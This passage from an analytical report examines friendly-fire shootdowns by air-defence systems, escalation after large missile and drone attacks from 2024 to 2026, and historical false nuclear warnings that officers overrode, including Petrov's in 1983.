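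Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more troubling account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out. People with knowledge of the events had told him that one operator had earlier received a correct encrypted reply from the jet, and that another had recognised its radar and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer system. If Eyer's sources were right, the crew of the Gettysburg, like that of the Vincennes, had correct information about the aircraft that never reached the captain.

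### Two shootings still without a full explanation

In the war between the United States and Iran that began in 2026, at least four American fighters appear to have been shot down by mistake. Three of them were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM attributed these three losses to Kuwaiti air defences in an "apparent" case of friendly fire (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). No finding has been published on the time available, the weapon's settings or what the operators saw, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether automation played a part.

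On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected and survived. In its preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributes the shootdown to "incorrect targeting" after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats, and the full investigation continues (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16. Automation played no known part, and the shot came from an aircraft rather than a ground battery or ship. The Pentagon now uses "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such cases (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The label is unhelpful because it sounds like a finding about the cause but only describes the result.

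### Time, identification or a different human role

The table compares the cases. No inquiry tested what would have happened otherwise, so the last three columns are judgements based on its findings.

| Case | Deaths | Time to decide | What the machine reported | Would more time have helped? | Would better identification have helped? | Would a different human role have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
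| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | About 2 minutes after launch | The jet, but not the missiles | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Under 4 minutes | A climbing airliner, correctly | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | None, as no target appeared | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | Probably | Yes | Probably |
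| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Not published | A ballistic missile | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Under 1 minute | A target in the wrong direction | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | Not published | Unknown aircraft | Perhaps | Yes | Probably |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | 0 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| F-16, 2026 | 0 | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

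The case for more time is strongest for the Tornado, because the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited. The operator who shot down flight 752 could also have used a few more minutes to get an answer from his superiors, or to notice that the target's apparent direction made no sense. More time is less likely to have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who misread the data repeatedly, because extra minutes help only if someone uses them to question the first impression. The officers on the Stark already had several minutes and did very little in that time.

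Better identification would have helped in most of the mistaken shootings, but the fix differed from case to case. The Tornado needed a working transponder, and the Vincennes needed a display that made it obvious when an aircraft was climbing. If Hawley is right, the system that shot down the F/A-18 was tracking a missile that didn't exist, and it needed a way to recognise false tracks. Even a perfect transponder on the aircraft might have made no difference at launch.

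These cases do not support a general conclusion about the human role. A person decided to fire on the Tornado, the Iranian airliner, the Ukrainian airliner and the American jets in the Red Sea. Human control seems to have failed in those cases because the person relied on the same faulty information as the machine, or on worse information. Only the F/A-18 may have been shot down by a launch that no one intended, and that happened under a rule meant to restore human control.

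A useful check therefore needs someone with separate information, the authority to stop the shot and enough time to do so. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no separate information, and the operator near Tehran did not wait for anyone with the authority to stop him. On the Stark, by contrast, the machine had too little freedom to fire. People also shoot down the wrong aircraft without automation, as American fighter pilots did in 1994 when they shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. Abraham lists failures of command, communication, coordination and identification among the causes.

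These mistakes did not start wider wars, but that is weak evidence that future ones won't. Most of the shots hit the shooter's own side or an ally. The United States accepted Iraq's apology for the attack on the Stark, and an exhausted Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In both cases, leaders had days to decide how to respond and good reasons not to fight. The shooting down of Flight 752 suggests that the risk of a crisis leading to a mistaken shot deserves more attention, because an existing crisis made that mistake more likely.

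### Why inquiries cannot give an error rate

Investigations start after something goes wrong, so they rarely cover crews that correctly held their fire or automatic batteries that destroyed real missiles without firing on airliners. *Meaning-less Human Control* has the same limitation, because its accounts of operators at work come from the Vincennes, flight 752, the Patriot shootings and the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Such cases are good evidence of how operators fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

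The selection can make the safer method look worse. Suppose automatic systems carry out 1,000 engagements and make two mistakes, while crews approving each shot carry out 100 and make one. Inquiries would report twice as many failures by automatic systems as by crews, although the automatic systems made mistakes at a fifth of the rate.

The totals from the invasion of Iraq are the closest available to real ones, and the error rate depends heavily on which total is used. Hawley counts two mistaken shots among 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent. Using the Defense Science Board's figure of 41,000 sorties, the rate is one mistaken shot for every 20,500 flights. The first rate is relevant to a commander who has just heard that a Patriot has fired, and the second to a pilot about to fly home. Neither rate shows whether automatic mode was more dangerous than manual control, because nobody has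 published how many of those aircraft each battery tracked, in which mode, and how often an operator rejected the computer's classification.

Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley knew of several "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but only from anecdotes. The near miss in the Red Sea became public largely because the same ship had just shot down another jet. To compare automatic and manual fire, armed forces would have to record every target their defences classified, including those they correctly left alone, and let outsiders study the records.

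## What large missile and drone attacks since 2024 show about escalation

Accident inquiries usually cover events only up to the shot. The wars since 2024 show more about what governments do afterwards, because the rough size of each attack and the date of the reply are often public. This information also allows a crude test of whether good defences calm a crisis by making retaliation later and smaller.

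### Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024

On 1 April 2024, an Israeli airstrike on an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus killed seven officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Twelve days later, Iran attacked Israel from its own territory for the first time, with about 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In*. Iran had publicly warned of an attack, and footage of the drones appeared on social media hours before they reached Israel. Israeli, American, British, French and Jordanian aircraft shot down nearly all the drones.

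Israel's armed forces claimed to have intercepted 99 percent of the weapons. Neither Israel nor the United States has released detailed figures, so Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, made their own estimate from press reports and videos. They estimated that about half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, leaving 50 to 70 that threatened Israel. Nine or ten of these hit, so the defence stopped 80 to 87 percent of them. On 19 April, Israel struck one air defence system near Isfahan. Iran claimed to have fended off the strike and did not retaliate.

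On 1 October, after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, Iran fired 181 ballistic missiles and no drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) argues that the failure of the April attack led Iran to drop its slower weapons and aim most of its missiles at a few targets. The switch to faster weapons cut Israel's tactical warning from hours to minutes. This fits arms race theories, which predict that a successful defence will encourage an attacker to use faster weapons.

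This time 44 or 45 missiles got through, 32 of them at Nevatim airbase. Fetter and Wright suspect that Israel engaged few of the missiles heading for Nevatim, to save interceptors for populated areas. They estimate that the defence around Tel Aviv again stopped 80 to 86 percent of missiles. Israel waited 25 days and then struck about 20 targets, mostly air defences and missile factories.

### Did interception keep Israel's replies small?

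Within a week of the April attack, CSIS wrote that missile defence "reduces pressure on policymakers to respond immediately or excessively". The researcher Azriel Bermant argued much the same in *How Iran's Attack Could Change Israel's Strategy* (Institute of International Relations Prague). President Biden reportedly advised Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win".

Iran's two attacks in 2024 fit this argument. The October attack scored more than four times as many hits as the April one, and Israel struck about 20 targets in response, compared with one in April. But neither attack killed many people, and Fetter and Wright attribute the light damage mainly to inaccurate missiles, conventional warheads, good shelters and Iran's choice of targets. Even with a weaker defence, Israel might have had few deaths and little damage to avenge.

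The Jerusalem Post's reconstruction of the Israeli leaders' debates hardly mentions the interception rate. In April, the ministers Benny Gantz and Gadi Eisenkot wanted a limited strike because they feared a long exchange of attacks. The defence minister and the military chief pressed for a harder one, and the head of Mossad wanted American support for whatever Israel did. By the end of October, Israel had destroyed so much of Iran's air defence that it could have attacked the nuclear sites. It held back because it was still fighting Hezbollah, it wanted Hamas to release hostages, and its commanders expected Donald Trump to approve an attack later.

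Defence did restrain Israel in another way, because Israel's need for American interceptors gave Washington some influence over the reply. The Biden administration wanted to know Israel's plans before sending a THAAD missile defence battery in October 2024, The Times of Israel reported. The deployment went ahead only after Biden and Netanyahu had spoken. *Is the U.S. Helping Israel—or Emboldening It To Take Bigger Risks?* (DePetris, 2024) raised the opposite worry, that American help could encourage Israel to take bigger risks. Both effects are plausible, since the same battery could give Washington influence over one Israeli strike and make the next less risky for Israel.

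Interception probably helped limit escalation in April 2024. It is hard to imagine Israel striking only one air defence site in reply if 60 missiles had landed. Interception made a small reply possible, but Israeli leaders chose one for other reasons.

### Attacking from behind a shield

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes without waiting for another Iranian attack. Bermant (2026) changes his earlier emphasis in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, arguing that confidence in their missile shield helped convince Israeli leaders that they could absorb Iran's retaliation. This matches the theory that interceptors are most useful against retaliation that a first strike has already weakened. Israeli aircraft hit launchers on the move and sealed the tunnels where others were hidden, and Iran never managed a salvo as large as the one in October 2024.

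The interception rate for this war depends heavily on which missiles are counted. JINSA, a Washington institute that works on Israeli security, counts 574 Iranian missiles, of which 273 were intercepted and 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. The rate is therefore 48 percent of all the missiles, or 85 percent if those that failed or fell harmlessly are left out. A government could also truthfully say that 91 percent did no serious damage, although at least 33 Israelis were killed.

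The war ended soon after a small attack that was mostly intercepted. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and on 23 June, after giving notice, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. One got through and hit a communications facility, but nobody was hurt. Trump did not retaliate, and a ceasefire began the next day. As in April 2024, there was both advance notice and effective interception, so nobody can tell which did more to limit escalation.

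In 12 days, the United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of all it had bought since 2010, and Israel was running low on its own interceptors. Both countries still attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If confidence in the shield had been their main reason for attacking, having fewer interceptors should have made them more cautious. Bermant could answer that they overrated what was left of the shield. But Iran's nuclear programme and weak air defences seem better explanations for why they attacked both times, with the shield making the attacks easier to risk.

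The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that North Korea, which also relies on missiles in tunnels and has poor air defences, may draw a lesson from seeing Iran's launchers trapped. It may disperse its own launchers early in a crisis and plan to fire first. This is the fear Schelling described, and it can arise without automation.

### The Gulf states intercepted most weapons and still struck back

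Iran responded to the February 2026 attack by firing at Israel and at the Arab states that host American forces. The table compares this war with the earlier attacks.

| Attack | Weapons fired | Known hits | What the attacked state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, April 2024 | About 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones | 9 or 10 | Struck one air defence system after 5 days |
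| Israel, October 2024 | 181 ballistic missiles | 44 or 45 | Struck about 20 targets after 25 days |
| Israel, June 2025 | 574 missiles and 1,084 drones | 49 missiles | Continued a war it had started |
| Israel, 2026 (first ten weeks) | 650 medium-range missiles, plus drones | At least 66 on civilian targets | Continued a war it had started with the United States |
| Gulf states, 2026 (first month) | At least 1,372 missiles and 4,415 drones | No reliable total | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia reportedly struck Iran in secret |

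Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reports that Israel's defences had stopped almost 90 percent of Iran's missiles. Many of those that got through carried cluster warheads. Once these opened, the defenders faced dozens of small targets and couldn't stop them all.

The UAE is the hardest case to reconcile with the theory that interception calms a crisis. Semafor's *The UAE shows defensive might and restraint* puts its interception rate at 95 percent on the second day of the war. Yet Emirati aircraft began bombing Iran in the war's opening days and carried out dozens of strikes, according to i24NEWS's *UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Saudi Arabia reportedly attacked too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that both governments had publicly described themselves as bystanders.

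Public restraint is poor evidence of what a government is doing. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has confirmed the reported strikes on Iran, though Semafor's *Saudi, UAE reportedly conduct retaliatory attacks on Iran* (2026) notes that they didn't explicitly deny them either. Less than a week after that report, the Combined Strategic Analysis Group's *Calculated Restraint* (2026), by international officers attached to US Central Command, still praised the Gulf states for avoiding offensive action.

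A long campaign can also let many weapons through even when the interception rate is high. Iran fired almost 3,000 missiles and drones at the UAE, and a defence that stops 95 percent of 3,000 weapons still lets 150 through. *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Gulf states had used at least 2,400 interceptors by 30 March, close to their known pre-war stocks. A defender running short of interceptors has good reason to destroy launchers before they fire.

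Chatham House's *Should the Gulf Arab states join the war against Iran?* (2026) adds a political reason to strike back. A state that only defends itself signals to Iran that it can attack without consequences. So interception may make a state's response to one attack milder, especially if the attack looks finished, but it has much less of this effect once leaders expect another attack soon. Alashray's *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (2026) reported that the Gulf states were still intercepting Iranian missiles and drones in November, this time after an American strike on Iran's Qeshm Island.

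### Seconds to fire in the Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and American destroyers usually shot down the missiles many miles away. But on 30 January 2024, one cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Flying at just under the speed of sound, the missile would have hit the ship about five seconds later.

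Nobody can examine a target and approve a shot in five seconds. The Gravely's crew made their useful decisions earlier, when they chose the gun's settings and got it ready to fire. The crew of the USS Stark had failed to do this in 1987. Public accounts do not establish which mode the Gravely's gun was in. Crews had slightly longer against ballistic missiles. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded American naval forces in the region, said a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot.

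On land that week, by comparison, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, on 28 January and killed three soldiers. Militias had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since October, and the United States had replied to some of those attacks with small strikes. Five days after the Tower 22 attack, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

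The missile that nearly hit the Gravely drew no comparable reply of its own. The United States and Britain bombed Yemen again on 3 February, but they had been bombing it since 12 January. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers were different groups and one bombing campaign was already under way. It still suggests that the size of a reply depends more on deaths than on the number of weapons fired. If interception calms a crisis, it would do so by preventing deaths that would prompt a larger reply.

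### Ukraine: many drones, many people

In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That is an average of about 170 drones a day, and about 24 drones for every missile. On its heaviest days, Russia has launched around 700 drones and missiles. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimates that Iran kept up that rate for perhaps two or three days in 2026.

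Most of these attacks are masses rather than true swarms, and Shaheds are slow enough to leave people time to act. At 50 metres per second, a Shahed takes more than half an hour to cross 100 km. Ukraine uses that time to send up interceptor drones, a new defence that it has built up. Each one costs a few thousand dollars and rams its target or explodes beside it. Typically, radar operators direct a pilot towards the Shahed, and the pilot finds it on a camera and chases it. On some models, software takes over for the last few hundred metres. In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of 1,000 interceptor drones a day.

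Each pilot can chase only one Shahed at a time, so human control has the same limit here as it does for the reviewer on a ship. Ukraine has mostly dealt with this limit by training more pilots. Cheap interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, though. In August 2026, Foreign Policy's *Europe's Dangerous Hesitation on Its Own Air Defense* warned that Ukraine didn't have enough Patriot missiles to protect its cities.

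Attack drones at the front need even more people. According to CSIS, a typical mission takes three to six people for one drone, including a commander who decides whether to strike. Software that recognises targets or keeps a drone on course is now routine, but CSIS finds that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing its target. Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which seems to contradict that finding. The earlier, more cautious statement fits better with the number of people each mission still needs.

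The attacks on Ukraine have grown over months as factories produced more drones. This is escalation in the ordinary sense, but it follows from budgets and orders and does not look like the runaway automated trading of the 2010 flash crash.

### Attacks on parts of Russia's nuclear forces

On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia built to detect incoming nuclear missiles. A few days later, another drone flew towards a similar radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 km from Ukraine. American officials feared that Russia might take the loss of its radars as preparation for a nuclear strike. Russia made no known nuclear response. The Armavir radar faces south-west, away from the main routes of American land-based missiles, and Russia could still check for an attack with other radars and satellites.

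On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several airbases with 117 small drones, which its security service had smuggled into Russia in trucks and launched nearby. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia also uses them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Zelensky said each drone had its own remote pilot. Ukraine also said software could help guide a drone if its link failed.

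Five days later, Russia fired more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had sent 472 drones on the night before the bombers were hit, so it would probably have launched much of this attack anyway. Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, so theories that stress survivable forces would predict a conventional response.

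Between the two attacks, Russia changed its published nuclear doctrine. The November 2024 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched in a massed attack and are crossing its border. The 2020 version mentioned only ballistic missile launches. Both versions also allow nuclear use after attacks on sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation, a description that could cover the radars and perhaps the bombers.

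Russia has not followed the broadest reading of these words. In March 2025, it reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, and it did not threaten to use nuclear weapons in reply. The doctrine permits nuclear use without requiring it, and it does not define "massed". Russian leaders can therefore ignore a raid by several hundred drones, but they would also have to judge from sensor data, perhaps within minutes, whether a larger raid was the start of a more serious attack.

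Iran has also hit an early-warning radar in Qatar, of a type the United States uses to watch for nuclear missiles. According to Breaking Defense, such losses make it harder for defenders to work out how many warheads are coming and where they will land, so they waste interceptors. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, losing a radar would also leave leaders with less information when deciding whether to retaliate.

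### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, which makes their four-day conflict more relevant than any of the Iranian cases. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India waited 15 days before firing missiles at what it called terrorist camps. Both sides then used drones on a large scale. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones.

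On 10 May, India struck several Pakistani airbases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country's armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether a missile heading for the base carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan fired conventional weapons at Indian bases that day, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire by the evening.

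If the adviser was right, Pakistan had less time to judge that missile than the Patriot crew had to judge the British Tornado. Pakistan could risk waiting because one missile could not have destroyed its nuclear forces. A large salvo against the sites where it keeps those forces would have been far more frightening, even with only conventional warheads.

An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus claims that quick detection of movements near the border sped up alerts during the crisis and left less time for checking. It gives no figures and names no system, so it is weak evidence that AI sped up the conflict. It also says that political control stayed intact, which agrees with the public timeline.

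### No known case of machines escalating by themselves

These campaigns include no documented case of an automated system widening a war by attacking a new target before anyone had decided to do so. Interceptors fired quickly, perhaps sometimes without approval for each shot, but people decided how to respond. Israel took 5 days to respond in April 2024 and 25 days in October. The reported Emirati strikes began within days, but they still required pilots and a government willing to send them.

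This is fairly good evidence that governments kept control of retaliation, but it is little evidence about the risk of a flash war. Israel's interceptors can't attack Iran, and in none of these conflicts were forces on both sides free to choose new targets without human involvement. These conflicts therefore haven't really tested the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe.

A smaller incident could also have gone unnoticed. No government publishes which batteries were in automatic mode or when operators overruled them. If a machine's mistaken shot had led a local commander to fire back, outsiders would probably have seen only two sides shooting at each other. Even the shootings of American jets over Kuwait in March 2026 remain largely unexplained.

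Causes are also hard to separate. Israel's reply in October 2024 followed more hits than its reply in April, but it also came after a second attack, during a war in Lebanon and shortly before an American election. With so few cases, almost any theory fits at least one of them.

There is even less evidence about nuclear forces. It comes from three cases: the attacks on Russian radars, the attack on Russian bombers and the India–Pakistan conflict. Only the India–Pakistan conflict involved two nuclear powers fighting each other. None of the three led to nuclear use, but if each had carried a one-in-ten chance of it, there would still have been a 73 percent chance of that outcome.

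## False warnings of nuclear attack that people overrode

Since 1960, early-warning systems have several times shown missiles that did not exist, and each time someone decided not to act on the warning. Officials and campaigners often cite these cases as proof that a person must stay in charge. The records only partly support that conclusion, because most of the people involved could also check a second machine and had several minutes to do so.

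### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland went into service at the end of September 1960. It scanned two fan-shaped areas of sky. A missile from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper, and a computer would calculate from the crossings where it had come from and where it would land. Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

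On 5 October, the radar detected the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado. The signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*).

A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and the radar had sent many more pulses before it arrived. The computer matched the echo to a recent pulse, which made the moon appear as close as a missile would be.

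NORAD had no second type of sensor to consult, because the United States did not yet have satellites that could detect launches. The computer's output gave no impact points, and the US Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* cites this as the reason NORAD's officers treated the alarm as false. The echo also took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, which is most of an intercontinental missile's flight time. Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had overseen the building of the radars, recognised the moon from a description over the telephone.

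Accounts differ on how frightened people were. The official history describes a technical problem and its solution. In Time's profile of Holmes, bombers waited on runways, and in a television re-enactment that Time reviewed, officers thought of advising Washington to retaliate. The Air Force had reason to play down the alarm, which television had reason to exaggerate. The warning doesn't reach the president in any of these accounts. The official history doesn't mention the popular story that officers calmed down because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

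Engineers soon filtered out the moon's echoes. Vehicles driving near the radar and the crew's own test equipment then caused false missile detections, and satellites and their debris later did the same. By July 1961 the engineers had found a remedy for each of these problems too.

### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

By 1979, American satellites could detect the heat of a launch, and radars could then follow the missiles. NORAD's computers combined the data and sent the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. In the early hours of 9 November, the screens in all three places showed a mass Soviet attack.

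*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Jimmy Carter the official explanation of the false alarm, most of it written by Harold Brown, the defense secretary. A simulated attack used for testing had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, a telephone conference one level below the one that includes the president. In less than six minutes, the participants agreed that the warning was false.

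The warning still reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. Robert Gates, then on Brzezinski's staff, recounts this in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him to say about 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says Carter himself received the alert, but Brown and Gates contradict this.

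Brown's account to Carter may have been too reassuring. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. That is hard to reconcile with a unanimous verdict in under six minutes. The missile counts probably differ because the simulated attack grew as it ran.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But The New York Times reported at the time that missile bases had gone on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

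According to the National Security Archive, test software somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. The Archive says the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, is a distortion, though PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* repeats it. After four months of tests, NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that human error, computer error or both could have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing software, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

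Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had told America's leaders about it especially worried him. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, took the worry more seriously, writing that such false alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

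### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later, it showed 200. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee. Within two minutes of the first warning, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

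The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, says the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start, because the boards displaying the computer's numbers also showed that the sensors had detected nothing.

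Hart and Goldwater list two more reasons why the officers did not believe the warning. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts received different numbers. If the fault had sent the same believable number to every post, the officers would have had only the sensors to rely on.

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in a communications device began changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the errors in the messages they were sending.

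The chip may not be the whole explanation. On 28 May, the same device had briefly displayed 9,000 missiles at one command post, a number that cannot be written with only zeros and twos. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

The alarm lasted 32 minutes, although officers at all the command posts had decided within minutes that it was false. The Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater say was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But the conference automatically set off other preparations. The airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for hours.

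On 6 June, NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false warnings returned. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the display, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, says that this alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference.

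### Thousands of alarms and four serious ones

Hart and Goldwater published official counts of the alarms the American warning system raised over 18 months. The lowest level of alarm was a missile display conference, in which the duty officers of the main command posts examined the data together.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
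| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which includes the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven display conferences a day, and roughly one in 26 concerned a possible threat. NORAD thought faults in computers and communications also caused false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

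Real objects triggered the other two threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to be on the call with four or five minutes left. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and Brown. The officer did not do so because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket stage falling out of orbit. Odom could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data were too uncertain for any confident decision.

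On 15 March 1980, sensors correctly detected four submarine missiles that the Soviet Union had fired in a training exercise. For a few minutes, the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes how officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it after about five minutes, once they knew where the missiles would land.

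*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, attributes the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and calls both preventable. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use standard military computers that were too weak for the job, so NORAD had put off 49 requirements for missile warning. Management was divided, with eight contractors answering to four offices. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD got the separate test site it had asked for, which cost $16 million.

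The two investigations differ on how serious the danger was. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was never close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right about launching missiles, since nobody with the authority to order a launch was on the call. GAO's warning applies better to smaller steps, such as bombers running their engines or an airborne command post taking off, which Soviet officers might have noticed and answered with precautions of their own. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

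### Petrov's five missiles and a Norwegian rocket

The Soviet record is much thinner. The best-known false alarm became public only in the 1990s, and most of the details come from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later about his own conduct.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. A land-based missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov's superiors needed most of that time for their own decisions. He said he decided in about five minutes.

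Petrov had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the satellites, which he thought had gone into service too early. The ground radars detected no missiles, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. It became strong evidence only several minutes after he had reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Petrov's report went to his military superiors, and there is no reliable account of it reaching the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

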